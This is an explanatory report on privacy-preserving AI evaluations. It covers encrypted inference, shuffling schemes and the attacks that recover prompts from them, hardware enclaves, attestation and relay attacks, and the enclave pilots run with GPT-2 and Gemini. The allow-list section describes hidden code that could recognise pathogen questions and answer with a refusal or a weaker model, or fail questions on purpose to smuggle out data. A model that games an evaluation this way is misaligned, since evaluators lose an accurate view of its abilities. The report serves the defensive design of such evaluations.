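A toy scheme shows how anyone can compute on a number they can't read. The institute chooses a secret key, 1009. To encrypt a number from 0 to 19, it adds together a random multiple of 1009, a small random multiple of 20, and the number itself. It might encrypt 5 as

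(70 × 1009) + (1 × 20) + 5 = 70,655

The company, which doesn't know the key, multiplies this number by its weight, 3, and returns 211,965. The institute divides that by 1009, which leaves a remainder of 75, and then divides 75 by 20, which leaves 15, the correct answer to 3 × 5. Numbers this small offer no security, and current systems use different mathematics, but the toy scheme has the same main weakness as the real ones.

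The extra 20 in the ciphertext is *noise*. Without it, every encrypted zero would be an exact multiple of 1009, and someone with a few of them could find the key. But noise grows with every calculation. The remainder was 25 before the multiplication and 75 after it. If the company now multiplies the result by an encrypted 1, whose own remainder is 21, the remainder should become 75 × 21 = 1,575. This is larger than the key, so the institute's division leaves only 566. The institute then decrypts the answer as 6 instead of 15, and neither side gets a warning.

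Real ciphertexts can likewise go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row. The company can then refresh them with *bootstrapping*, a slow operation that allows more multiplications without decrypting anything. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a system for running encrypted models on several GPUs, needed 5,890 bootstraps to process one 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. On one Nvidia B200, a newer GPU than the H100, a bootstrap took 14.5 milliseconds, so 5,890 of them would take about 85 seconds, roughly a third of the 241 seconds that the whole prompt took on that GPU.

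Encryption also makes the model much bigger. Jayashankar and colleagues used CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext. The company doesn't encrypt its weights, but it has to convert them into a form it can multiply with ciphertexts. Llama-3-8B normally takes up about 16 gigabytes, but its converted weights took up 112,000 gigabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues found a regular pattern in the converted weights and used it to compress them to 982 gigabytes without losing any information.

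### Replacing softmax with polynomials

CKKS can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so softmax again needs an approximation. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, use a method that starts with smaller scores. A short polynomial can't follow the exponential function closely over a wide range, but it can over a narrow one. They therefore halve the scores several times, apply the polynomial, and undo each halving with the identity

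softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / (softmax(x)₁² + … + softmax(x)ₙ²)

For example, the softmax of the scores 1 and 0 is about 0.731 and 0.269. Squaring these gives 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.881 and 0.119, which is the softmax of 2 and 0. The division needs a polynomial too, and every round of doubling uses up more multiplications.

The polynomials have to be longer to cover a wider range of possible inputs, and language models occasionally produce extreme values. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces the range in two ways. It puts a fixed public prefix before each prompt, because the most extreme values tend to occur at the first few tokens. It also transforms the weights, without changing what the model computes, so that a value that would have been extreme in one position is spread over many.

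Matrix multiplication can take longer than softmax. When Fan and colleagues timed one layer of Llama-3-8B with an older method, the matrix multiplications took 45 of the 59 seconds, and softmax took less than 5. Converting weights as they were needed took up most of the multiplication time. Fan and colleagues designed a system that converts each weight less often, and it was 4.5 times as fast.

Approximation could make the model's answers less accurate. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes another multi-GPU system, reports an error of only about 0.035% in the model's final internal values. But the polynomials are accurate only within a chosen range. Fan and colleagues chose theirs by running the model on Wikipedia articles and ordinary web text and adding a safety margin. Questions about culturing pathogens, or prompts written to get around a model's safety training,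 could produce values outside that range, where a polynomial can be very inaccurate. The institute might then mistake a garbled answer for ignorance or a refusal. Jayashankar and colleagues leave unusual and adversarial inputs to future work. They checked their encrypted model on multiple-choice questions because the 128-token limit ruled out standard benchmarks.

The encryption protects the institute's secrets better than the company's. The weights stay on the company's server, but in the system that Fan and colleagues built, the customer needs a table that is part of the weights to turn each token into a list of numbers before encrypting it. Fan and colleagues treat all the weights as public, which suits Llama but not a closed model. The company does learn the length of each prompt.

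The encryption also doesn't show that the company ran the right model. Jayashankar and colleagues say that homomorphic encryption alone doesn't protect against a server that returns false results. The company would have to add a proof that it ran the computation correctly, which would take more computing power.

### How far encrypted inference is from frontier models

The fastest published results for Llama-3-8B have improved quickly. The table shows how long a 128-token prompt takes:

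| Work | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | one H100 | 370 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | eight B200s | 43 s |
| Fan and colleagues | one H100 | 366 s |
| Park and colleagues, as You and colleagues report | one RTX PRO 6000 | 116 s |
| Park and colleagues, as You and colleagues report | several GPUs | 20 s |
| You and colleagues | one H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |

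Most of the gain on a single H100, from 370 seconds to 94.5, seems to come from better mathematics. You et al. got the faster time using methods developed by Park et al. When You et al. ran the program from *Cerium* instead, their system took 10.6 seconds per layer on one H100, the same as Jayashankar et al. had.

Jayashankar and colleagues needed about 0.03 seconds to run the same prompt without encryption on one H100. So even with the best of these systems, encryption makes the model about 3,000 times slower. The institute could still get one-token answers to 500 short multiple-choice questions in three hours, using eight GPUs that cost far less than the staff time spent writing the questions. That would be practical if the institute wanted to test Llama-3-8B.

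Frontier models are much larger than Llama-3-8B, and one with a trillion parameters has 125 times as many. If time and memory grew in proportion, the eight GPUs would need 45 minutes to produce the first token of each answer, and the compressed weights alone would take up over 120,000 gigabytes. Many large models save work by using only a small part of their weights for each token. If the tokens are encrypted, the company can't tell which part each one needs, so it would have to use all the weights or let the choice leak.

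These times cover only the first token. Long answers take longer, especially from models that reason for thousands of tokens before they reply. If every token took as long as the first, a 1,000-token answer from Llama-3-8B would take six hours, and 500 such answers would take about four months. An ordinary model avoids most of this work by storing intermediate results in a *cache*. *Cachemir* (2026) and *ROSETTA* (2026) use such a cache in encrypted text generation, and both include Llama-3-8B among their test models. *Cachemir* estimates the total time from measurements of separate components. *MOAI* (2026) also adds up component times for Llama-3-8B, but for a prompt of only 8 tokens.

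Prompts can be longer if only part of them is secret. Fan and colleagues report that Park and colleagues process public tokens unencrypted and encrypt the rest. The institute could send its standard instructions unencrypted and encrypt only the question. It would still struggle to encrypt a task that involves reading a long document or a large program.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the speed and cost of enclaves, concludes that enclaves are currently the only practical way to protect language models while they run. The newer results weaken that conclusion for short tests of small models, but not for tests of frontier models.

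### Scrambling instead of encrypting

Because functions such as softmax are so slow to compute on shares, some researchers have tried computing them on unencrypted numbers in a shuffled order. A model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called the token's *hidden state*. In *PermLLM* and similar schemes, the parties do the faster steps on shares. Before a non-linear step, they shuffle the hidden states into a secret random order and show them to one party, which applies the function at full speed. This works because many of these functions treat every position in the list alike. *PermLLM* claims inference "within 3 seconds" over a long-distance connection, on a model with 6 billion parameters.

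The designers argued that nobody could undo the shuffle, because even a list of 100 numbers has more possible orders than anyone could try. *Hidden No More*, the conference version of the 2025 paper by Thomas and colleagues, shows that an attacker can guess the text instead of the order. In the usual kind of language model, the first hidden state depends only on the first token. An attacker with the weights can run the model on every possible first token and see which one produces the observed numbers. Shuffling doesn't prevent this, because the list still contains the same numbers. The attacker then does the same for each later token. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 50-token prompt, this takes at most 5 million guesses instead of 100,000⁵⁰.

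Thomas and colleagues first tried this on unshuffled hidden states from two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and recovered at least 99.7% of 1,000 prompts exactly at every layer they tested. They also report nearly perfect recovery from shuffled states, including with the three kinds of shuffling used in published schemes. According to the abstract of *Hidden No More*, the attack also works against various defences that add random noise.

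The attacker usually needs the model's weights. An ordinary cloud provider might not have them for a customer's private model, but in an evaluation, the institute wants to hide its questions from the company that made the model. That company has the weights, so if it sees the shuffled hidden states, it has everything it needs to run the attack.

Later work has found the same weakness in other schemes. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on shuffled caches that recovered every token in its test prompts, but put only about 29% of them in the right position. Even a jumbled list of the words in a question about pathogens would be a serious leak for the institute. The attack depends on the operator reusing the same secret settings for several requests. Another simple disguise is to renumber the model's vocabulary so that the server doesn't know which word each number represents.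 *DeepInvert* (2026) notes that this gives little protection by itself, because an attacker can often match the renumbered words to those of a public model. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends treating a model's final hidden states as no less sensitive than the text.

Thomas and colleagues offer a replacement, Cascade, which they say is efficient and secure against their attack and earlier ones. Cascade may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Two of the broken schemes came with a mathematical argument for their security, but Thomas and colleagues found that it didn't apply to language models.

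## How does a hardware enclave run a test that neither side can read?

An enclave is a part of a computer that the computer's operator can't read. It decrypts the questions and runs the model on them normally, which avoids the huge overhead of computing on encrypted data. In the TRUCE experiment, running Llama2-7B in an enclave barely slowed it down.

An enclave requires both sides to trust the companies that made its chips. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a Google service that uses enclaves, points out that whoever designs the hardware can always add a hidden way to get data out. An enclave is useful to the institute only if the institute believes that the chip maker and the operator won't work together against it.

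Suppose the institute and the company agree to run the 500 questions in an enclave at a cloud firm. Either can rent the machine. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the only privilege the renter gains is being able to switch it off.

### What the chip protects

A cloud server usually runs several *virtual machines*, which are software copies of a complete computer. The program that manages them, the *hypervisor*, can normally read all of their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that turn a whole virtual machine into an enclave. When the enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The key stays in hardware that no software can read, so an engineer who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in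 the protected memory.

The operator keeps control of the power and the network. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a guide to running private models on other people's machines, acknowledges that its design can't prevent the operator from interrupting the work. The design also can't fix a security hole in the software that runs inside the enclave.

The institute sees none of this hardware. It only receives messages over the internet, and someone could fake an enclave's messages with an ordinary computer. To rule this out, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into every chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip, unless the secrets have leaked or the manufacturer has mishandled its own certification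 keys.

### Measuring the software

A genuine chip could still be running a program that copies the questions to the company, so the institute needs to know which software is inside. It learns this from *measurements*, hashes of the software that the machine takes as it starts up. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. For example, the firmware hashes the operating system, which then hashes the application.

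A common way to combine the hashes is to keep a running value r. It starts at zero, and each new layer changes it:

rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(layer i))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing one file in the operating system changes its hash and every later value of r. A malicious application can add entries to the chain, but it can't remove its own entry, because the layer below recorded that entry before the application ran.

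The chip puts the measurements into an *attestation report* and signs it. The report also includes the chip's firmware version and a small free field, which the software in the enclave can fill with any value. This field is useful later, when the institute needs a key to encrypt its questions.

The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, firmware and software that has to behave correctly. A flaw in any layer could expose the questions, so it helps to have as little software as possible. Trask and colleagues recommend an operating system without a keyboard, screen or remote login. Remote login would let an administrator change the program after the chip had signed the report.

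### Rebuilding the software from source

The institute now has a signed hash, but the hash doesn't show what the program does. The company could publish harmless source code and load a different program into the enclave. If the hash were the same on every visit, the institute would know that the software hadn't changed, but not what the software was.

Two people can compile the same published source and get different hashes, because many build tools insert the current time or put files in a varying order. A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so everyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. The institute can then compile the program itself, or ask an auditor to, and compare the hash with the one in the report. If the company has substituted another program, one person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose it.

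Every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished program into an enclave image. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, gives two fallbacks for when this isn't possible. The parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or use a program that a third party has built and checked. Both leave more room for error than matching hashes.

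Even a perfect match doesn't protect against a malicious build tool if everyone downloads the same one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about a setup that fetched enclave build tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

The chip's own firmware is closed source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because the institute has to trust the manufacturer's signatures anyway. The firmware is also the same for every customer, which stops an operator from preparing a special version for one victim. The institute can reject reports from outdated versions.

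### Opening an attested channel

The institute still needs a way to send its questions so that only this enclave can read them. An *attested channel* does this by tying an encryption key to the report:

1. The enclave generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. The institute sends the enclave a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The enclave hashes its public key together with the nonce, puts the result in the report's free field and has the chip sign the report. It sends the institute the report and the public key.
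4. The institute checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the measurements match the software it has approved, and that the free field matches the hash of this public key and this nonce.
5. If everything matches, the institute encrypts its questions so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read them, and sends them.

The company does the same with a nonce of its own. It can encrypt its weights in advance and leave them in ordinary cloud storage, because it only has to send the enclave the short decryption key. The two sides can also compare the public keys they received to confirm that they reached the same enclave.

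If the report didn't include the enclave's public key, the operator could put its own server between the institute and the enclave. The server would pass the institute's nonce to a real enclave, receive a real report, and forward it with the operator's public key in place of the enclave's. The signature, measurements and nonce would all be correct, but the institute would encrypt its questions with the operator's key. The operator could copy the questions and pass them on to the enclave, so the test would run normally and the institute wouldn't notice.

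Leaving out the nonce causes trouble if a key leaks. Suppose an attacker stole an enclave's private key in March and kept a copy of its report. The enclave has since shut down, but the report still has a valid signature and names the stolen key. Without a nonce, the attacker can show this report to the institute in October and read everything the institute sends. A nonce prevents this because the attacker would need a report that includes October's nonce, which the March enclave can no longer produce. Slides by Sardar (March 2026), a security researcher at TU Dresden, list Meta's AI service among the vulnerable systems and note a lack of fresh evidence. Meta has since updated its specification to include a nonce from the client.

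The institute has to make these checks itself or choose someone it trusts to make them. In the Google service that Anderson and colleagues audited, a user's phone instead contains a fixed public key, and a central Google system called Borg Prime checks the enclaves' reports for the user. The auditors judged this to be good protection against a rogue employee. But Google as a whole could still make Borg Prime approve a modified program that copies the data. A phone user may accept that risk, but an institute that wants to hide its questions from Google can't let Google do the checking.

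The company has a similar problem with the key to its weights. It could store the key in the cloud firm's key-management service, under a rule that releases it only to an approved enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the rule can decrypt the weights, and that the cloud firm could bypass the rule. They suggest that owners of particularly risky models keep the key service offline except when an enclave needs it, which should be easy for a test that runs once.

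### Relay attacks on attested connections

Many systems build this exchange into TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The combination, called *attested TLS*, has proved hard to get right.

An attestation report identifies a type of chip and a program, but not the owner of the machine. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, studied an Intel protocol and a draft internet standard that both send attestation evidence in place of the usual web certificate. An attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to another machine that has a genuine chip and the right software. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organisation an enclave's machine belongs to, this is dangerous only if the attacker can physically tamper with the second machine. The institute would therefore want proof that the chip is in the agreed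 data centre.

In a *relay attack*, the institute connects to the attacker's machine but receives a fresh, genuine report from the right enclave. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection during the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which the two ends agree on keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, and found all seven insecure.

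Their analysis assumes that the attacker has obtained the enclave's private TLS key, perhaps through a leak or because the software generated it from poor random numbers. The attacker forwards the institute's nonce to the enclave and gets back a new report that identifies the enclave's public key. The attacker then uses the private key to complete its own handshake with the institute. The institute accepts the connection because the nonce and public key are correct.

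The public catalogue of security vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Several suppliers have acknowledged it. In September 2026, one of them, Privasys, stopped using attestation during the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say that Meta's service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast were still vulnerable that month.

Van Lare (2026) replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw is in one way of connecting reports to TLS and that the chips' own signatures are intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells enclave software, but the point is correct. *TEE Anchor* even treats a report that includes the server's certificate as robust against relays, while Sardar and colleagues count binding to the server's public key among the broken methods. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one assumes the private key can leak. If it can, the five-step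 exchange above is no safer, since anyone with the key can read whatever the institute encrypts for it.

A better design also includes in the report a value derived from the TLS connection's secret. The two ends of each TLS connection agree on a new secret, so an attacker in the middle, with one connection to the institute and another to the enclave, has a different secret for each. The institute will then see that the value in the enclave's report doesn't match its own secret. Sardar and colleagues want attestation to take place after the handshake, because the connection's final keys don't exist until the handshake is nearly over. The institute's software must then hold back the questions until it has checked the report, even though the connection already works.

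The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a working group whose charter, on the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, calls for a protocol that ties fresh attestation evidence to each TLS 1.3 connection without changing TLS. The group has competing proposals. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Reddy, 2026) describes attestation during the handshake, and *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes it after the handshake. In April 2026, the group's page didn't yet list a document for the protocol.

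Sardar leads both the critical analysis and the proposal that would benefit from it. But the main findings have passed peer review for a conference, and an earlier standard proposal was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that requires no changes to existing applications or their TLS libraries. The system attests that the server's temporary contribution to the TLS secret came from inside the enclave, and it holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

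### Adding a GPU

A large language model runs mostly on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. The questions and weights have to travel from the processor to the GPU, and the operator could try to read them on the way.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode. The GPU has a built-in signing key and produces its own attestation report. After checking that report, the enclave on the processor opens an encrypted connection to the GPU. The GPU keeps the decrypted data in its private memory and turns off debugging tools that could expose it. The institute therefore has to verify two devices and trust two manufacturers.

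Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the GPU can decrypt the data, so the CPU passes on ciphertext and doesn't need an enclave. If an accelerator has no confidential mode, the hardware can reserve it for the enclave, but the data travels to it unencrypted, an arrangement Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight".

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré combined an AMD enclave with a confidential H100 and measured the added delay. Checking both devices took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. After that, most of the extra time came from encrypting the many small instructions and data transfers between the processor and the GPU. A model with 3 billion parameters handled 22% fewer queries per second on average, while one with 32 billion handled only 0.3% fewer. The larger model slowed less because it spends more of its time computing inside the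 GPU.

Those figures are averages over batches of 1 to 128 prompts. Biderman and colleagues found that the overhead rose significantly in batches of 32 or more. They discount this because a chat service rarely uses such batches, but an institute with 500 questions ready probably would. Even a 30% delay would hardly matter for a test that takes an hour. Their demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with closed-source virtual-machine code, so they acknowledge that its users still had to trust Azure.

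A frontier model needs many GPUs. A trillion-parameter model with 2,000 gigabytes of weights would fill 25 H100s of 80 gigabytes each, which would take four eight-GPU machines. Every GPU would need attestation. The links between GPUs would also need protection, because they carry the model's intermediate results, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the questions from those results.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their 2025 guide. Nvidia advertises encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs, which should help within one machine. Trask and colleagues used a single H100 in 2026 and describe clusters of many machines as the next milestone. There is still no published evidence that an evaluator and a model owner can share a sealed cluster of that size.

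### Two parties in one enclave

The enclave described so far protects its contents from the cloud firm. In an evaluation, the institute also has to protect its questions from the company, whose code runs inside the enclave and reads them as plain text. Memory encryption doesn't stop that code from sending the questions out over the network. The company also has to protect its model's weights from the institute's grading program, which might copy them.

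If the calculation is simple, both sides can read all the code beforehand. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short open-source program that compares two numbers, prints the name of the richer one and deletes everything. Both check that the enclave is running this program, then enter their balances.

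PySyft, the software that Trask and colleagues use, extends this to programs that the two sides write separately. The enclave starts with a public program that both sides have checked. The institute and the company then submit their code to it, and each can inspect the other's. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it.

The institute has to write its test before it has seen the model, so the company can upload a *mock*, a fake model that accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. The institute uses the mock to find mistakes in its code. The institute could also provide a few harmless fake questions so that the company can check that its model will read the real ones correctly. If the model uses a standard interface, the company can name that interface instead of uploading a mock.

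Joint approval works only if both sides are willing to show their code. A company may regard its inference code as a trade secret because it reveals the model's architecture. The grading code may likewise reveal what the institute is looking for.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic try to avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the code. Their enclave contains a general-purpose program for loading and running models, and everyone can audit that program. The model's architecture and weights arrive later as encrypted data. The same program can then run many models, so the parties don't have to review new code for each one. This works well if the program can run the company's model efficiently, which is less likely if the company relies on software written for that model alone.

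Trask and colleagues instead let each side hide part of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden part calls only functions on an *allow-list*, such as those that add or multiply arrays of numbers in the open-source library PyTorch. The reviewer sees the rest of the code and the enclave's confirmation that the hidden part passed.

### How far an allow-list can be trusted

The reasoning behind the allow-list is that a program can do only what its parts can do. If every permitted function just turns numbers into other numbers and affects nothing else, the same is true of any combination of these functions, however long or secret. The hidden code can't open a network connection or write to a disk, because it has no function for doing so.

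This holds only if the checker catches every call. Python, the language most AI researchers use, lets a running program assemble the name of a function, so searching the text for forbidden names isn't enough. The list also has to be right. PyTorch's function for loading saved models sounds harmless, but its older default mode could run commands hidden in the file. A permitted function might also contain a bug that lets specially chosen numbers overwrite other parts of memory. Trask and colleagues explain the argument but don't report a test against code written to evade the checker.

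They also assume that a program's smallest building blocks contain no secrets. Companies get much of their speed from custom GPU routines, which they may want to hide. A routine that isn't in an open library can't go on the list unless someone inspects it. Trask and colleagues ran into this problem when they couldn't rewrite the code for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to use only open-source components.

A second barrier would make the allow-list less critical. The public software in the enclave could run the hidden code in a separate process that has no network or disk access and receives only the questions. A hidden routine that did something unexpected would still have to break out of that process. The institute would be relying on the operating system, which is large and has its own bugs, but it could inspect the source.

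Neither barrier controls what the hidden code puts in its output. The company's code could return a question word for word instead of an answer. If the company later received the answers, it would have the question. The two sides therefore have to agree on exactly what leaves the enclave and who gets it.

Limiting the enclave's output limits how much information the company can hide in it. A total score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂(501), or about 9 bits. A list showing whether the model passed each question can carry up to 500 bits, enough to encode roughly one short question. To send such a message, the company's code would have to fail some questions on purpose, which would distort the score. If only the institute receives the results, the company cannot retrieve the message from them.

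The institute may want to read the full answers to see how the model went wrong. If the grading code receives only text from the model and never has access to the weights, this exposes the company no more than answering customers through its API does. Even grading code that had access to the weights could not leak much of them through the answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each hold at most about 1 megabyte. That is enough for a short system prompt, but the trillion-parameter model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes.

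The allow-list doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. Hidden code that only does arithmetic can still recognise questions about pathogens and switch to a refusal, or run a weaker model than the one the company sells. To address this, the enclave would have to record a hash of the model, which someone could later compare with the version in use. The allow-list also doesn't stop hidden code from taking longer on some questions than others, which an operator watching from outside might notice.

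### Running the test and shutting down

Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave decrypts the weights and the questions, runs the model, grades the answers and releases the agreed result. The party that rented the machine could cut the power at any point. A company that rented the machine and expects a bad score might do this, claim a technical fault and ask to start again. The agreement should therefore require every attempt to be reported, including unfinished ones.

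The enclave must shut down after the test, because hidden code could keep the questions in memory and return them in a later run with looser output rules. At shutdown, the chip destroys the memory key, so anything left in the memory chips or on the disk is ciphertext that nobody has a key for. Shutting down the enclave is simpler than asking the company to delete every copy of the questions from its own servers.

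Encrypted copies of the weights and questions may still exist outside the enclave, along with services that can release their keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could restart an old enclave program with a known security hole. The program would still produce a genuine report, and any key service that still listed the program as approved would send it the key. After the test, the institute and the company should both withdraw the enclave's permission to obtain their keys.

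## What happened when organisations tried enclaves?

In 2024, OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, ran a trial evaluation in an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The trial used no real secrets. In 2026, Google DeepMind used PySyft to let outsiders test one of its commercial models on prompts they wanted to keep from Google.

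### A rehearsal with public data

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. The UK institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, as a stand-in for a secret test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024), explain that they weren't studying attestation itself. They wanted to see whether two organisations could use an enclave to agree on a computation, which they did in five steps:

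1. Each organisation set up a server, called a *Datasite*, on its own machines. It loaded its model or questions there, along with a mock.
2. A researcher used the mocks to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules about what data it could use, when it could run and who would get the result.
3. Reviewers at both organisations read the code and the rules and signed their approval. They could check the enclave's attestation through services run by Microsoft and Nvidia.
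4. The Datasites sent GPT-2 and the questions over an encrypted channel to an enclave on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, whose confidential mode was still in public beta.
5. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the code took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The enclave took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to receive the files, run the model and return the result. The participants spent the other 96% of the time agreeing what to run.

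Those 27 minutes are probably close to the minimum. Anyone can download GPT-2 and CAMEL-bio, so a careless reviewer couldn't have leaked anything. Someone at Anthropic protecting its best model would surely read the code more slowly, and might also want a lawyer's opinion. The code was also easy to review because the pilot didn't hide GPT-2's architecture. The 28 minutes apparently exclude the time spent setting up the servers and getting permission to take part. Trask and colleagues list internal approval time as one of their measures of the method, but they give no figure for it.

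The 71 seconds can't be scaled up to estimate how long a large test would take, because they include both file transfer and computation, and Trask and colleagues attribute most of the delay to immature software. The institute in the earlier example has 100 times as many questions, and a trillion-parameter model is about 670 times as large as even the biggest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Transfer alone could matter for a model that size, since copying 2,000 gigabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes.

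GPT-2 also fits on one GPU, so the pilot couldn't show whether a model spread over many GPUs would stay secret. Trask and colleagues left that question to later work, along with how two organisations would schedule and pay for a large job.

### Testing Gemini on reserved prompts

On 27 August 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind had opened Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to what they called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI.

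AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate's unused reserve set. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons (2026) keeps such reserves to replace prompts over time. It reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a scheme for rating benchmarks, against a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks rated. Sending unused prompts through an ordinary API would have reduced that advantage.

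The enclave ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Google sent the model's weights into the enclave, where Google's serving software ran the model, receiving prompts and returning answers over a connection internal to the machine. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the two evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or answers.

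AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. Its grading method therefore seems to have stayed outside the enclave, so this part of the pilot didn't test the harder arrangement in which an evaluator hides its grading code from the model owner. MLCommons had to trust AVERI with the prompts, though AVERI already had representatives in the MLCommons groups that wrote the benchmark's hazard definitions and marking criteria.

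Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Double Blind Evals*, the joint report on the 2026 pilot by Trask and colleagues, gives no further details of this test.

They describe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as "frontier-class", which is generous. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, notes that Google had presented it as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family. By the time of the pilot, it had been generally available for a year. Its weights were still a commercial secret, though, and Google had to be willing to put them in a machine that was also running outside software.

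### What AVERI could not check

AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that handled its prompts, because the team had kept some of Gemini's proprietary routines. The allow-list didn't restrict the code it couldn't inspect, either. Attestation can show that Google didn't replace this code, but not what the code did with the prompts. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it.

Trask and colleagues don't say how much of the code went unchecked, or describe a separate barrier that kept it off the network. The local connection to the model wasn't enough, because a program that receives prompts locally may still be able to open an outside connection. AVERI therefore had no technical assurance that the unchecked code couldn't send its prompts out.

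AVERI couldn't check for itself that the enclave's operating system was built from the source code Google publishes. Each build uses private signing keys as an input, so AVERI couldn't compile the source and get the same hash. Google also publishes the hashes that users should expect to see, so AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published. But it had to rely on Google, and on the outsiders who had validated Google's build process, that this version came from the published source.

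AVERI also relied on Google for the attestation. In Trask and colleagues' design, each party checks the chip maker's signature itself, without a central service. In the pilot, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so part of AVERI's evidence that Google was running the agreed software came from Google.

### Google as owner, operator and verifier

The case for enclaves rests on the assumption that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against the user. This is reasonable for a hospital that rents a Google machine to store its records, since Google gains little by reading them. But AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from the company that had made the model and was also running the cloud.

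That would leave the chip makers as the only independent safeguard, and the attestation arrangement weakened even this one, because a dishonest Google could approve a modified program without any help from Intel. Borg Prime, the system that checks enclaves for Google's phone users, has the same weakness. The software in the enclave also included Nvidia's attestation tools, but checking the GPU doesn't reveal what the rest of the machine is running.

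Google could have seen the evaluator's test prompts only by deliberately undermining its own system, so Isaac and colleagues put it too strongly when they write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The enclave is still a big improvement on a no-logging agreement, which a single engineer or a badly configured log can break by accident. Someone at Google would have had to plan the breach, probably with help from colleagues who run the cloud or write the serving software. Google also sells this enclave service to other customers and would risk losing them if anyone found out. There is no evidence that it tried to see the prompts.

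How much Google's three roles matter depends on what the evaluator is worried about. AVERI's prompts lose their value mainly if they end up in training data, and an enclave makes that much less likely. An institute with classified questions needs secrecy most, but it would also have the most reason to object to Google's roles, because it has to worry about Google as a whole and about any government that could give Google orders.

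The 2024 pilot did better in this respect, because neither Anthropic nor the UK institute owned the cloud or checked the attestation:

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot (AVERI's test) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret |
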